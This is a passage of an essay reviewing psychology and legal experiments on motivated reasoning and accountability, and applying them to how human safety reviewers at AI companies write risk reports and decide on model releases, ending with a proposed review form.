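In late 2014, 889 Danish city councillors took part in an experiment about elderly care, a service they are responsible for. They saw a table of raw numbers for two suppliers and had to say which performed better. From the table, they could calculate that one supplier had a satisfaction rate of 83.0 percent and the other 74.7 percent. The question had a right answer, unlike the ones about nuclear weapons and capital punishment that Tetlock and colleagues used.

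Some councillors saw the suppliers labeled A and B. Others saw one labeled municipal and the other private. Danish parties have argued for more than two decades over whether private firms should provide public services, so these labels could make the right answer welcome or unwelcome. The researchers had asked each councillor's view on the issue beforehand. A third group also saw the municipal and private labels, but learned before seeing the table that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better. In 2016, 2,109 members of the public went through the same experiment.

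People's politics were strongly connected with their answers under the political labels, but not under the labels A and B. The table below gives estimates for people with the strongest views.

| Group | Had to give reasons | Correct when the answer was unwelcome | Correct when it was welcome | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | No | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 |
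| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Requiring reasons widened the councillors' gap by 19 points and narrowed the public's by 17. The widening and the difference between the two groups were statistically significant, but the narrowing was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The councillors got better at reading a table they liked and worse at reading one they didn't, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their wider gap.

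In a second experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to compare two schools. Those who expected to justify their answer spent 29.3 seconds with the information open, compared with 24.3 seconds for the rest. The public's time also rose, from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds. This casts some doubt on Liu's tentative conclusion, drawn from the Chinese judges, that written reasons work by making people deliberate. The councillors deliberated longer too, but the same demand made their bias worse in the experiment that measured it.

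The extra bias came from councillors who had held office for at least five years. The demand for reasons had no detectable effect on those elected the year before. There were fewer newcomers, so this contrast is weaker than it sounds, but the written arguments support it. Experienced councillors tended to argue from the figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise wrote more often about conditions in local government, such as fairness or the education of staff. Newcomers and members of the public argued in much the same way whichever supplier had won.

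A keen interest in politics doesn't seem to explain this, since the most politically interested members of the public were the ones whose bias fell. The researchers suspected that holding office causes it. Voters punish politicians who change their minds, so politicians learn to treat a request for reasons as a request for a defense. This is still a guess, because nobody assigned people to office at random, and those who win several elections may have been good at explaining away bad news before they took office.

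The experiment tested the effect of expecting to justify an answer, not the effect of writing the reasons first, since the box for the argument was on the same page as the question. The wording may also have affected the result, because it asked for advocacy. The researchers asked councillors what they would emphasize in the table to persuade an opponent that their answer was correct. Tetlock and colleagues found the most self-criticism in people who couldn't guess their reader's views, whereas the councillors knew their reader would disagree whatever they said.

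In an AI company, the nearest equivalent to an experienced councillor would be someone who has written several risk reports and answered the critics of each. If a model gets low scores on a set of biology questions, this person writes that the scores are low. If the next model gets high scores, the person writes that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. Both statements are true, and the second may well be the right response to the high scores. A newcomer would have been less likely to think of it. But leaving the report to newcomers wouldn't solve the problem, because the veterans also know which tests are broken.

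### When the reasons absorb the bias

Judges can give a full set of legal reasons for a decision that something else has influenced. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments with serving Chinese judges, confirmed that facts outside the law could sway them, and examined how they justified the results. The judges found ways to rationalize their decisions at almost every step of a legal argument, and most of those steps have a counterpart in a safety review. The examples on the right are hypothetical.

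| What the judges did | What a safety reviewer could do |
|---|---|
| Interpreted a legal standard or concept strategically | Decide that "fully automate" means success on every task, or only on most |
| Finessed whether a law applied | Treat a new model as a small update that needs no separate analysis |
| Inferred or denied that one thing caused another | Credit a good plan for an experiment to the participants' training and not to the model |
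| Inferred or denied that someone could have foreseen a harm | Describe a way around the safety filters as too unusual to plan for |
| Drew different conclusions from the facts | Blame low scores on faulty tools, or accept them as a sign of weakness |

A reviewer who wanted to find danger could use every row as well, by making the opposite choice.

Liu and Li's results show that bias and thorough reasoning can coexist in one opinion, which is why Liu and Li doubt that elaborate reasons guarantee transparency. The results don't show that asking for reasons made the judges more biased. If a company starts to require written reasons, bias may shift, so that a reviewer who used to approve a model on a hunch now approves it on a narrow reading of the threshold. The verdict is the same, but the file looks much more respectable, and a reader may trust it more than a bare "approved".

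The bias is especially hard to see when it affects how much weight each piece of evidence gets. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) reported six studies of hiring and college admissions in which people's decisions depended on candidates' race or gender. Participants justified their choices by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications. They could do this to favor their own group or another one, and it made them look unbiased to themselves and to others. For example, someone who prefers a male candidate might say that experience matters most when he has more of it and that education matters most when he has more of that, and either view would be normal for an employer to hold.

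The same thing could happen with test results. Suppose a reviewer combines a written test and a trial with human participants into one danger score, and any model scoring 50 or more is over the threshold. Model A gets 80 on the written test and 30 in the trial. Model B gets 30 on the test and 80 in the trial. If *w* is the weight on the written test, the combined scores are:

Model A: 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w*

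Model B: 30*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 50*w*

Model A scores below 50 only if *w*, the weight on the written test, is less than 0.4, and model B only if *w* is more than 0.6, so no single weight clears both. But a reviewer who uses a weight of 0.3 for model A and 0.7 for model B gives each a score of 45 and clears them both. In the first report, the reviewer explains that written tests are artificial, and in the second, that the trial was small and its participants unusually able. An outsider would find nothing to object to in either report alone, and would have to compare them to notice that the reviewer had changed the rule.

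Reviewers sometimes have good reason to change how they weigh the evidence, such as when a test becomes too easy to be informative. A change between two reports may therefore be weak evidence of bias. If every change across ten reports favored release, that would be harder to explain without bias.

### Writing for an assigned side

People who have to argue for a position tend to move toward it, even when it was assigned at random. Competitive debating is a good test of this because organizers assign sides at random and debaters are used to arguing for things they don't believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before the debate.

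One motion in a debating competition was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters on that motion could earn money for accurately judging factual claims, such as whether more than 35 percent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought that open borders within Europe had done their country more harm than good. At the start of the competition, before anyone knew which side they would argue, the two groups had given the same answers to questions like this. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing the motion were about 7 percentage points more inclined than their opponents to believe factual claims that helped it. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

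An hour of hearing the other side's best arguments didn't close either gap. The debaters had been listening, since they could name 3.5 opposing arguments on average afterwards, up from 2.8. Most of the difference in factual beliefs remained when Schwardmann and colleagues asked again on the second day of the online competitions. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either, though the data don't rule out some improvement in the debaters' predictions about who would win.

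The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, but the two groups were equally biased in their predictions about the other rooms. An experienced reviewer might similarly stay fairly accurate about a model's scores while becoming too sure that the overall case for release is strong.

These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. They seem to come partly from preparation, because debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and then apparently did not allow for this imbalance. Experienced judges at the competitions predicted the bias quite well, so bias can persist in a community that knows about it.

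*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students were more likely to predict a win for the side they had been assigned to represent, even though legal training stresses that most legal questions have two sides. In a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools, 391 students acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. They were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. Afterwards, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges fell in between. In most of the classes, students had known their roles for 40 minutes at most.

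Before predicting, some students read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral, sober observers, but it made no detectable difference. A reviewer who has spent a month drafting the case for release may therefore benefit little from being told to be objective.

Spamann calls this "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning" because the effect outlasts the role. Once the hearing was over, the students had nothing to gain from believing in their side. They may have been fitting the evidence into one coherent story, which people tend to do regardless of what they want to be true. The distinction matters for Kunda's theory, but much less for a company deciding how far to trust the person who drafted the argument.

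Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, found that people hardly need to argue for a side to become biased toward it. In their first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for stealing $1.5 million. The story stated outright whether he had done it. Participants then played either his lawyer or the prosecutor in a computer game. The lawyer had to press the space bar within two seconds whenever the word "guilty" appeared under Harrison's picture, and the prosecutor did the same for "innocent". The five best players in each role won $10.

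This game revealed nothing about Harrison, yet across ten experiments with 3,104 people, merely having an incentive to advocate changed beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias appeared even when people could earn money by forming true beliefs, and also among professional lawyers. In one experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger went further than Spamann's reminder by warning participants that their role might bias them and telling them they could win only by judging Harrison accurately. They concluded that the effect of advocacy is automatic and that people can't control it.

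If having a side is enough to bias someone's reasoning, writing reasons before the verdict can't fully correct the bias. Anyone who writes a safety case already has a side. Google DeepMind has a separate body judge the safety case, so its advocate doesn't give the verdict. But if the developers also brief that body in person, or stay on to advise it about what the test results mean, their advice may carry the same bias as the document they wrote.

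Liu tested having judges delegate the writing of their reasons, much as American judges do when clerks draft their opinions, and found that this reinforced the judges' own biases. One possible explanation is that these judges missed the chance to discover, while writing, that an argument fails. Another is that judges follow a first impression more easily when they know a competent person will find reasons for it. The second would be more worrying for an AI company, because its executives always have competent people to write for them.

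At Anthropic, the draft Risk Report comes before the executives' decision and ought to inform it, unlike a justification that a clerk writes after the judge has settled the result. The two processes become more alike if the executives signal in advance which verdict they expect. The experts would then be writing for an assigned side, and the executives would be reading a justification for a conclusion they had reached without reasons.

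### The verdict that is easiest to defend

Lerner and Tetlock warned in their review that a demand for reasons can strengthen a bias when the biased option also looks easiest to justify. The rules partly determine which option that is. In the experiments on rules and fairness in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing tended to keep closer to the formal rule, according to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*. Departing from a rule is harder to defend than following it, because the defense takes several paragraphs instead of one sentence, and a critic can attack any of those paragraphs.

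A safety reviewer with a numerical threshold is in the same situation. If a model scores just below the threshold but worries the reviewer for reasons that are hard to express, it is much easier to write "the score was below the threshold" than to explain the worry. If a harmless model scores just above a badly chosen threshold, it is easier to cite the score and hold the model back. Requiring reasons therefore pushes toward leniency in the first case and caution in the second, even if the reviewer wants neither.

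Colleagues also affect which judgments look easy to defend. In the advertising experiment, *Do the Right Thing*, agency staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. When they expected to justify their predictions, account managers and researchers relied more on the data, while creative staff relied on it less. Each group relied on the kind of evidence its own department respected. Having to justify their predictions also made people more confident in them, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

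An AI company could have a similar division. Researchers who build tests may feel safest citing scores, while those who try to break the filters by hand may feel safest citing the attacks that worked. A demand for reasons could then push the two groups further apart and make both more confident.

Another possibility is that people who expect questions give moderate answers so that nobody can accuse them of a serious mistake. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested this in *Accountability* by asking 160 students to predict the grades of an undergraduate called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some students also learned that Robert was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for more than two months, facts that other people had already described as useless for predicting grades. Half of the students expected a recorded interview about how they had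 reached their answers, and the rest knew their answers would be confidential.

The average grade was 3.0, so the distance of a prediction from 3.0 shows how much a student made of the evidence.

| What the students knew about Robert | Distance from the average, answers confidential | Distance from the average, interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and useless details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
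| Hours of study and more evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant details moved everyone's predictions toward the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The predictions moved a little under half of the way among students whose answers were confidential, and more than four-fifths of the way among those who expected an interview. A second task, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, gave very similar results.

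The students expecting an interview were as bold as the others when they had only good evidence, and bolder when they had more of it. If they had only been playing safe, they would have stayed near the middle in every row. They seem to have tried to use everything they were given. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that his short relationships showed emotional instability. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that expecting to justify a judgment made people use more information without making them better at telling which information was useful.

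A short calculation shows why this is an error. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being over a danger threshold, then gets a result that is nine times as likely from a model over the threshold as from one under it. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Ten further results that are equally likely from either kind of model multiply the odds by 1 each time, so the probability stays at 90 percent. A reviewer who instead counted each of those ten results as 50 percent and averaged all eleven would arrive at about 54 percent. If the first result had been strong evidence of safety and lowered the probability to 10 percent, the same averaging would raise it to about 46 percent.

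System cards report many results, some of which bear very little on any particular threshold. A reviewer who must account for all of them may give too little weight to the one that matters. The reviewer would then be too lenient if that result was a warning, and too cautious if it was reassuring. Because this error doesn't depend on wanting either verdict, a demand for reasons can cause it even in impartial reviewers.

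Fear of blame can also push a reviewer toward or away from adding safeguards. In the earlier example, the right cutoff for adding them was a 1 percent probability of danger. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will use the same cutoff if the blame matches the harm, with 99 units of blame for missing a dangerous model and 1 for delaying a harmless one.

Written reasons can change these numbers. A well-argued file might protect the reviewer after a disaster. If it cut the blame for missing a dangerous model to 9 units, the cutoff would rise to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, and the reviewer would clear a model that seemed 5 percent likely to be dangerous. But if the reviewer has had to write down a doubt that investigators could later quote, the blame might rise to 999 units. The cutoff would then fall to 0.1 percent, and the reviewer would insist on safeguards for a model with only a 0.5 percent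 chance of being dangerous. The reviewer's estimate of the danger is the same in both cases, so this isn't motivated reasoning, though an outside observer would find it hard to tell the difference.

### Do safety reviewers resemble the councillors or the public?

The Danish results suggest that if a company started demanding reasons, its reviewers would become somewhat less biased if they are like the public, but more biased if they are like experienced councillors.

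Professional training does not always lead people to reason as the councillors did. In an American study, 253 sitting judges interpreted laws in ways that did not vary with their cultural values, although they were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and marijuana. The answers of 217 lawyers did not vary with their values either. Law students, however, were nearly as biased as the public, so perhaps the judges and lawyers had learned to set their politics aside by working in a job that prizes impartiality. The councillors seem to have learned the opposite, since their job prizes loyalty to a position.

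*Motivated Reasoning in the Field* contrasts judges' apparent immunity to motivated reasoning in questionnaires with evidence from their own writing, which could become polarized in high-stakes decisions. A safety review is closer to such a decision than to a questionnaire.

Auditors are again a useful comparison because they owe the public an independent opinion and the client good service. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge* reports an experiment in which auditors who had served the client better were less willing to challenge its preferred accounting when they saw good service as a sign of their commitment to the client. This difference disappeared when they saw good service as progress toward a goal. Client pressure can also backfire. Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma client satisfaction turns a discerning mind to mush* describes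 auditors who felt that a client's pressure threatened their image of themselves as independent professionals, and who responded by proposing larger corrections than auditors who felt less pressure.

The same people can act as advocates or judges, depending on which part of the job they have in mind. An AI safety review may depend heavily on whether the reviewers see their role as helping a launch or checking it. An executive who pressures them too openly might even get a stricter review.

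Reviewers share some of what may make councillors defensive. They put their own or their company's name to a verdict, defend it in public, and return to much the same question a few months later. But reviewers have no voters to punish them for inconsistency, and an AI company may win some credit for admitting a mistake. Anthropic's downgrade of its February verdict over the missing filters is only weak evidence of an open mind, because a missing filter is a plain fact. It would be more telling if a company reversed a verdict after rereading evidence it already had.

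Years of experience alone probably won't settle which group reviewers resemble, since experience made the councillors worse but made the debaters better in their factual beliefs. A better test would vary whether reviewers had a position to protect. An experimenter could give everyone the same early test results and pick half of them at random to sign a verdict. Everyone would then see new results that pointed the other way, and a random half of each group would have to justify their final answer. If having to give reasons made the signers stick to their first verdict more, they would resemble the councillors, whereas if it made them stick to it less, they would resemble the public.

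An easier approach would be to read companies' published reports and record what kind of argument each one uses when the test results are welcome and when they aren't. Experienced councillors revealed their bias by changing the subject when the figures were against them. But AI tests do become less informative as models improve, often at about the time their results become unwelcome, so a reader would need to find cases in which a test had the same flaw all along and the company mentioned it only after a bad score.

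## Review procedures that limit the choice of reasons

Some review procedures go further than asking for reasons. They rule some reasons out, or make reviewers write down reasons they might prefer to omit. For example, if reviewers had to list a test's flaws before anyone ran it, they could not wait for a bad score before raising them. Experiments on these procedures have had somewhat more encouraging results than experiments on reason-writing alone, but few participants had as much at stake as people working on a launch.

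### Criteria fixed before the results

Reviewers can decide in advance which results count, how much weight each gets, and what score puts a model over the threshold. They can then no longer clear two models by weighting the written test differently for each, as in the earlier example.

The best-known evidence for fixing criteria first is a 2005 hiring study by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen. Participants judged men and women for stereotypically male jobs, such as chief of police. They decided that the job required whatever qualities the male candidate had, though they didn't see the men as having better qualities. When participants committed to criteria before learning the candidates' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

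Uhlmann later worked with Tierney, Hardy and colleagues to repeat parts of this work with a much larger sample. *Creative destruction in science* reports that the original bias did not reappear. Male evaluators tended to favor women, and participants who thought themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the female candidates. Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the study and tried not to look sexist. So people may still adjust their criteria to suit whichever candidate they favor. But the replication did not retest the commitment step, so the evidence for that remedy is still one small experiment from 2005.

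Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested the remedy in a situation more like a safety review. Parents and people who expected to have children read about research comparing day care with care at home. Some had to say which of two research methods was more valid before they learned what the studies using each method had found. People who hadn't committed to an answer rated a study's method lower when its results contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs did not predict how they rated the studies, and they changed their minds more in response to the evidence.

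Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed these data to separate beliefs from wishes. They looked at people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. A smaller experiment had found that such people preferred whichever method made day care look harmless. In the new data, they preferred the method that supported what they already believed. Committing in advance therefore removed the influence of beliefs, and the reanalysis found no influence of wishes. This also counts against Kunda's account, though less heavily than it might, because the researchers inferred people's wishes from their child care plans. Wishes did matter in the trivia game, where chance determined what each person wanted.

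Prior beliefs can help reviewers judge whether a study is sound, but reviewers can easily count them twice. In the coffee example, a person who was 90 percent sure that coffee was harmless should have dropped to 50 percent after a study found harm. Suppose this person first decides, because of the result, that there is a 56 percent chance the study was botched. They then return to their original 90 percent and update it as if 56 percent were the ordinary failure rate for such studies. They end up 78 percent sure that coffee is harmless because they have used their opinion of coffee both as a starting point and as a reason to doubt the study. Rating a test's reliability before seeing the score prevents this double counting while still letting reviewers use their prior beliefs.

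Reviewers can also write down the scores they expect before they see the results. In Ebersole's other experiments, some people predicted how well they would do at a hard anagram task, and others reported afterwards what they would have predicted. The predictions made beforehand were further from actual performance, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their verbal ability more. A reviewer who has written "about 30 percent" will find it harder to treat a score of 60 percent as what everyone expected.

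Preset criteria work less well when the people who set them can guess the results. A reviewer who knows how the last model scored can choose a threshold that the next one will probably stay under or cross, depending on which verdict the reviewer wants. The bias then affects the choice of criteria instead of the judgment made after the results, and the reviewer can introduce it while following every rule on record.

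### Arguments against one's own side

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston returned to the capital punishment experiment to test ways to stop people from judging unwelcome studies more harshly. Telling participants to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially did not help. But the bias disappeared when participants had to consider the opposite, by asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. This question targets the habit of asking "Can I believe this?" about findings they like and "Must I believe this?" about findings they dislike.

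Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried a similar method on people with a side to defend. They put 98 business students in pairs, and one student in each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. They were rewarded for guessing close to the real figure. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. After reading the case but before guessing, half the pairs also read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

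| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The plaintiff role and the list-making were both assigned at random, so the fall in the prediction gap measures the change in bias, b3 in the earlier equation. The gap shrank by about $17,000, but this estimate is rough because there were only 49 pairs, and the 95 percent range runs from about $3,000 to $31,000.

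The improvement probably didn't come from the warning about overlooked weaknesses. In earlier research by the same group, just telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. It may matter that people think of the objections themselves, since the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study heard the other side's best arguments for an hour and remained as biased as before.

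Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, used the same kind of exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a judge would award, even among those who strongly disliked ambiguity. It did not remove the bias in their opinions of what settlement would be fair. A prediction can later be checked against a right answer, but people can reasonably disagree about what is fair. The exercise may therefore help a safety reviewer more in predicting whether outsiders will get around a set of filters within three months than in judging whether the filters are good enough.

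The exercise may work less well on real cases. Stark and Milyavsky report that researchers who tried it on practicing lawyers with actual cases found no reduction in overconfidence. They suspected that lawyers with more invested in the outcome resist such exercises. If so, the exercise could be least effective in the week before a launch, when a company would most want it to work.

The most encouraging result for safety reviewers comes from auditors. Many auditors start out wanting to support the managers' figures, and they tend to dismiss evidence against the assumptions behind those figures. In *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions*, Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) had some auditors concentrate on documenting evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion, while others documented evidence both for and against it. The second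 group was less dismissive of evidence against the managers' estimate. They wrote more of it down and interpreted it differently, then evaluated a biased estimate better and took better action afterwards.

Both groups had to document evidence, so the experiment shows that the kind of documentation matters, which Liu's robbery case could not show. But the group that did better on a biased estimate may have done so partly because it was more suspicious of managers in general, which would be a disadvantage when the managers are right. An AI company should also avoid always asking for evidence of danger, because a reviewer who already leans toward holding a model back needs to look for evidence that it is safe.

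Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the same exercise reduced the influence of an initial figure on car valuations, and it might also reduce the influence of an earlier verdict. A reviewer could list reasons why the verdict on the previous model might not apply to the new one.

### Numbers and separate questions

A reviewer who writes that a danger is "unlikely" could mean a probability of 1 percent or 40 percent. The reviewer may not have decided which, and colleagues who strongly disagree about the probability may all accept the word. Stating the probability as a number removes this ambiguity. It also lets readers compare the estimate with a cutoff, such as the 1 percent in the earlier example about adding safeguards, and check later whether events the reviewer called 10 percent likely happened about a tenth of the time.

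Writing down an estimate as a number does not remove bias from it. If the wish to launch has lowered a reviewer's estimate from 5 percent to half a percent, the reviewer will write down half a percent. Working out the number may help more. In Chen and Libgober's highway experiment, doing a cost-benefit calculation reduced partisanship even among people whose figures were inconsistent.

Reviewers who use numbers may neglect whatever is hard to count. Auditors of companies with several parts, for example, have often overlooked risks that don't show up in a part's figures, and earlier attempts to correct this failed. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, with 88 audit partners and managers who were planning such audits. Some participants were asked to split the judgment into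 smaller ones and take notes. These participants noticed and responded to the non-numerical risks better than those who made a single overall judgment, and they responded to the numerical risks just as well.

This experiment concerned attention more than motive, so it doesn't show that separate questions reduce the influence of what a reviewer wants to conclude. But a reviewer who must write a note on each danger can't easily use a good average score to dismiss them all. A model might, for example, do poorly on most of a biology exercise but give unusually good advice on one difficult step, and the separate note on that step would preserve the finding.

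### Showing the evidence in stages

Forensic examiners face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner notes details in a mark from a crime scene, such as where its ridges end or split, and compares them with a suspect's print. The mark is often smudged, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find the details they are looking for in the smudge. Sequential unmasking, promoted by the psychologist Itiel Dror and others, requires the examiner to record an analysis of the mark before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and must record each change.

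In a 2015 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the details they saw in one print, both before and after seeing a second print to compare it with. In about 90 percent of declared matches, the examiner had added or removed at least one detail during the comparison. The study recorded one false match, and that examiner had added almost all of the matching details after seeing the second print.

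A change doesn't prove bias, because the second print can draw attention to a real detail the examiner had missed. The study also didn't compare examiners who worked in stages with examiners who saw everything at once, so we can't tell from it how many errors the procedure prevents. It shows that examiners often revise what they see, and without the earlier record nobody could have told which details they noted before seeing the second print.

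In an AI review, the equivalent of the smudged mark is often a run that faulty tools may have spoiled, as in Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise. Before seeing any scores, one person could read the logs and decide which tool faults were serious enough to invalidate a run. This would prevent reviewers from blaming the tools only when the scores are unwelcome. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, a dissertation by Celniker (2022), supports the same approach for people judging research on political questions.

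Companies can't conceal everything that might influence a reviewer. Staff usually know when the launch is, and a log may make it obvious whether the model succeeded. The person who decides what to withhold has also seen all the information. Hiding too much can do harm, because a reviewer may dismiss a fault as trivial without knowing that it also occurred in three other tests.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

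A company can judge its reviewers by how well they reason (process accountability) or by whether they turn out to be right (outcome accountability). Many psychologists have preferred process accountability. People who expect to answer only for results may become anxious or cling to past mistakes, and it seems unfair to blame them for bad luck.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be scored on their process, their accuracy, or an equal mixture of the two. All of them had first taken the same forecasting training. They gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The other half came from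 habits associated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gave an event a 75 percent chance of happening, and a 25 percent chance of not happening, would score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happened. Lower scores are better. The table compares the averaged forecasts of each group. Its last column gives the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

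| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent constant probability |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes did best, and their lead over those held accountable for process tended to grow during the tournament. But the differences were small, and among individual forecasters they were even smaller and depended on the measure of accuracy. Forecasters who weren't accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.411, but the researchers had recruited them differently and given them no training.

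In every group, people who used the recommended methods forecast more accurately. Yet the group with the most to gain from reporting those methods was the least accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that focusing on standard practice discouraged people from experimenting and learning from results. They tested only one form of process accountability, and a different one might have worked better.

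Process accountability did make people more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their predictions after reading 10.6 percent of the comments from the process group, compared with 8.2 percent of those from the outcome group. These changes improved the predictions by about the same amount whichever group the comment came from. A company that rewards good explanations may therefore get reviewers who persuade its executives more often but are no more accurate.

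*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how both process and outcome accountability can decay. Under process accountability, people may follow procedures only to deflect critics, or spend their effort on looking rigorous. Under outcome accountability, they may manipulate the score. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year, changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to smooth earnings growth. Forecasters could raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions or by describing their errors as "almost right".

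Outcome accountability has a further problem in AI safety, where outcomes are rare and hard to interpret. If a company adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless anyway. Reviewers can instead make smaller predictions that can be checked soon. They might estimate the chance that an outside team will double a test score, or that someone will find a reliable way around a filter within 90 days.

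Even predictions take time to reveal a bias. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 25 independent bad outcomes a 10 percent chance. If that estimate is right, there is only about a 3 percent chance that six or more will happen. If the true probability is 30 percent and wishful thinking led the reviewer to underestimate it, that chance is about 81 percent. So 25 predictions would usually expose a bias this large, but a company that made one prediction per release might take years to accumulate them, and the reviewer might have left by then.

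### A review form

The form below illustrates one way to combine these procedures, but nobody has tested the combination. The experiments support the first and third steps most strongly, while the case for a numerical verdict rests more on the argument that vague words hide disagreement.

| Step | What the reviewers write | What this fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Which analyses count and how to combine them, known flaws, how long testers will keep trying, the result that would mean "over the threshold", and the scores they expect | Weights, stopping point and standard of proof | Who chooses the analyses and where the line goes |
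| Before seeing the scores | Which runs to discard, judged from the logs by someone who hasn't seen the scores | Excuses that apply only to unwelcome runs | Flaws that the logs don't show |
| After seeing the scores | Every planned result, the strongest evidence against the answer they lean toward, and whether they would have raised each objection if the result had been the opposite | Omission of unwelcome evidence | How seriously they take that evidence |
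| Verdict | A probability for each danger, with a short note on anything the scores leave out, and then the verdict that follows from a cutoff chosen in advance | Words that can mean almost anything | The probability itself |
| After the verdict | Any departure from the original plan, the verdict the plan would have given, and several predictions that someone else will score | Unrecorded changes of rule | What the company does about a bad record |

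Suppose reviewers apply the first step to the earlier example of five analyses, each of which had a 20 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 90 percent chance of clearing a safe one. They must list all five analyses in advance, report every result, and follow the majority, instead of stopping at the first welcome result.

The table compares this rule with the alternatives. In the "half shared" columns, all five analyses give the same result half the time and vary independently the other half.

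| Rule | Dangerous model cleared, independent | Dangerous model cleared, half shared | Safe model cleared, independent | Safe model cleared, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first that clears the model | 67% | 44% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Use one analysis chosen beforehand | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the majority of five | 6% | 13% | 99% | 95% |
| Clear the model only if all five do | 0.03% | 10% | 59% | 75% |

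The majority rule makes fewer mistakes than a single analysis, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Requiring all five analyses to agree makes releasing a dangerous model less likely, but it would hold back a safe model 41 percent of the time if the analyses were independent. The company can choose between these rules by weighing the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of holding back a safe one, provided it chooses before anyone sees the results.

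The form does not stop a reviewer from choosing five lenient analyses. If each had a 40 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the majority would clear it 32 percent of the time. That is worse than using one of the original analyses, although the file would look more thorough. A reviewer who hoped to find danger could choose five strict analyses. If each had only a 60 percent chance of clearing a safe model, the majority would clear it 68 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

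The form also doesn't specify how hard the testers should push the model. If a poor scaffold lowers the model's performance in every run, all five analyses may indicate that the model is harmless, even though the reviewers followed the plan. Fixing the amount of effort in advance prevents testers from stopping as soon as they get a score they like, but that amount may still be too low. The expected scores offer a partial check. If the model does much worse than the reviewers predicted, they have a written reason to suspect the scaffold, even if they wanted a low score.

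### What the form costs

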